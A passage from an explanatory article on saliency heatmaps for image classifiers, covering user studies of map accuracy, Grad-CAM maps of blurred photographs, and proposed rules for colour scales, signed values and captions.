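Map accuracy matters, but viewers' scores did not rise steadily with it. Nobody shown a map that was 55% or 70% correct got more than three quarters of the predictions right, and the difference between those two groups was negligible. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so the study does not show that small errors are harmless. Many people scored near chance even with perfect maps. The maps showed where the evidence was but not what it was, and viewers had to work out that the height of the line mattered. The classifier was simulated and always right about the peak or valley, so real networks could be harder for viewers to learn.

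*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, found that heatmaps helped people less than confidence scores in most comparisons of the two. Unlike heatmaps, scores helped people agree with the network more often when it was more confident. In one medical study, heatmaps improved diagnosis when shown with the network's predictions and scores, but not when shown alone.

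### Maps of blurred images

Blurring a photograph can lower the class score and move the heatmap. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a man holding a fish. With moderate blur, the network's confidence in "fish" fell from 1.000 to 0.390, and its Grad-CAM map shifted from the fish to the man. After further training on blurred images, its confidence recovered to 0.944, but the map still highlighted the man.

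They then trained a network to produce, from a blurred image, the map that an ordinary network gives for the sharp version. In a study, 32 participants each marked the important parts of ten sharp photographs and rated three maps for each photograph. For blurred images, the ordinary network's maps of the sharp versions scored 7.83 out of 10 on average. The new network's maps scored between 6.00 and 7.21, depending on the blur, and the ordinary network's maps of the blurred images scored between 3.05 and 4.98.

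Zhang and colleagues call the higher-rated maps more truthful, but the participants were judging whether the map fitted the label. The researchers accept that the ordinary map shows which parts of the blurred image influence the network's prediction. If the network recognises a blurred fish by the man holding it, a map that marks the man shows users a fault they need to see, which a map trained to mark the fish could hide. The low ratings may therefore reflect a fault in the network.

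### Rules for drawing a heatmap

These experiments rarely varied how the heatmaps were drawn, so the case for particular drawing rules rests partly on arithmetic. Maps that users will compare need a shared scale, whether they show different images or different classes for one image. *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023) explains that, for a related kind of heatmap, separate scales reveal more detail within each map, while a shared scale makes the maps' strengths comparable. A tool can offer both if it labels them clearly and states where it clips the values. Changing the threshold τ should not change the scale, since it does not change the map.

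Heatmaps should use one colour for evidence for the class, another for evidence against it, and a neutral colour at zero. GeoXplain does this by default for signed values. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues recommend showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative values only if they mostly trace the same edges as the positive ones. For decisions near the threshold, hiding a negative region could conceal the reason for a rejection, as it would with the collar at τ = 0.9.

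The class score and the decision threshold τ should appear beside the map, since people cannot reliably read a score from colours. The display should also include a map for the strongest competing class on the same scale, and preferably a map of the difference between the two, because the BagNet results suggest that people are poor at subtracting one map from another by eye.

For the clear cat photograph, the margin map's colour scale would run from −2 to 2, with the ears and whiskers in one colour and the collar in another. The caption would read "cat 0.88, threshold 0.70, accepted; margin over dog 2.0". The foggy photograph's map would be almost blank on the same scale, with the caption "cat 0.55, threshold 0.70, rejected; margin over dog 0.2".
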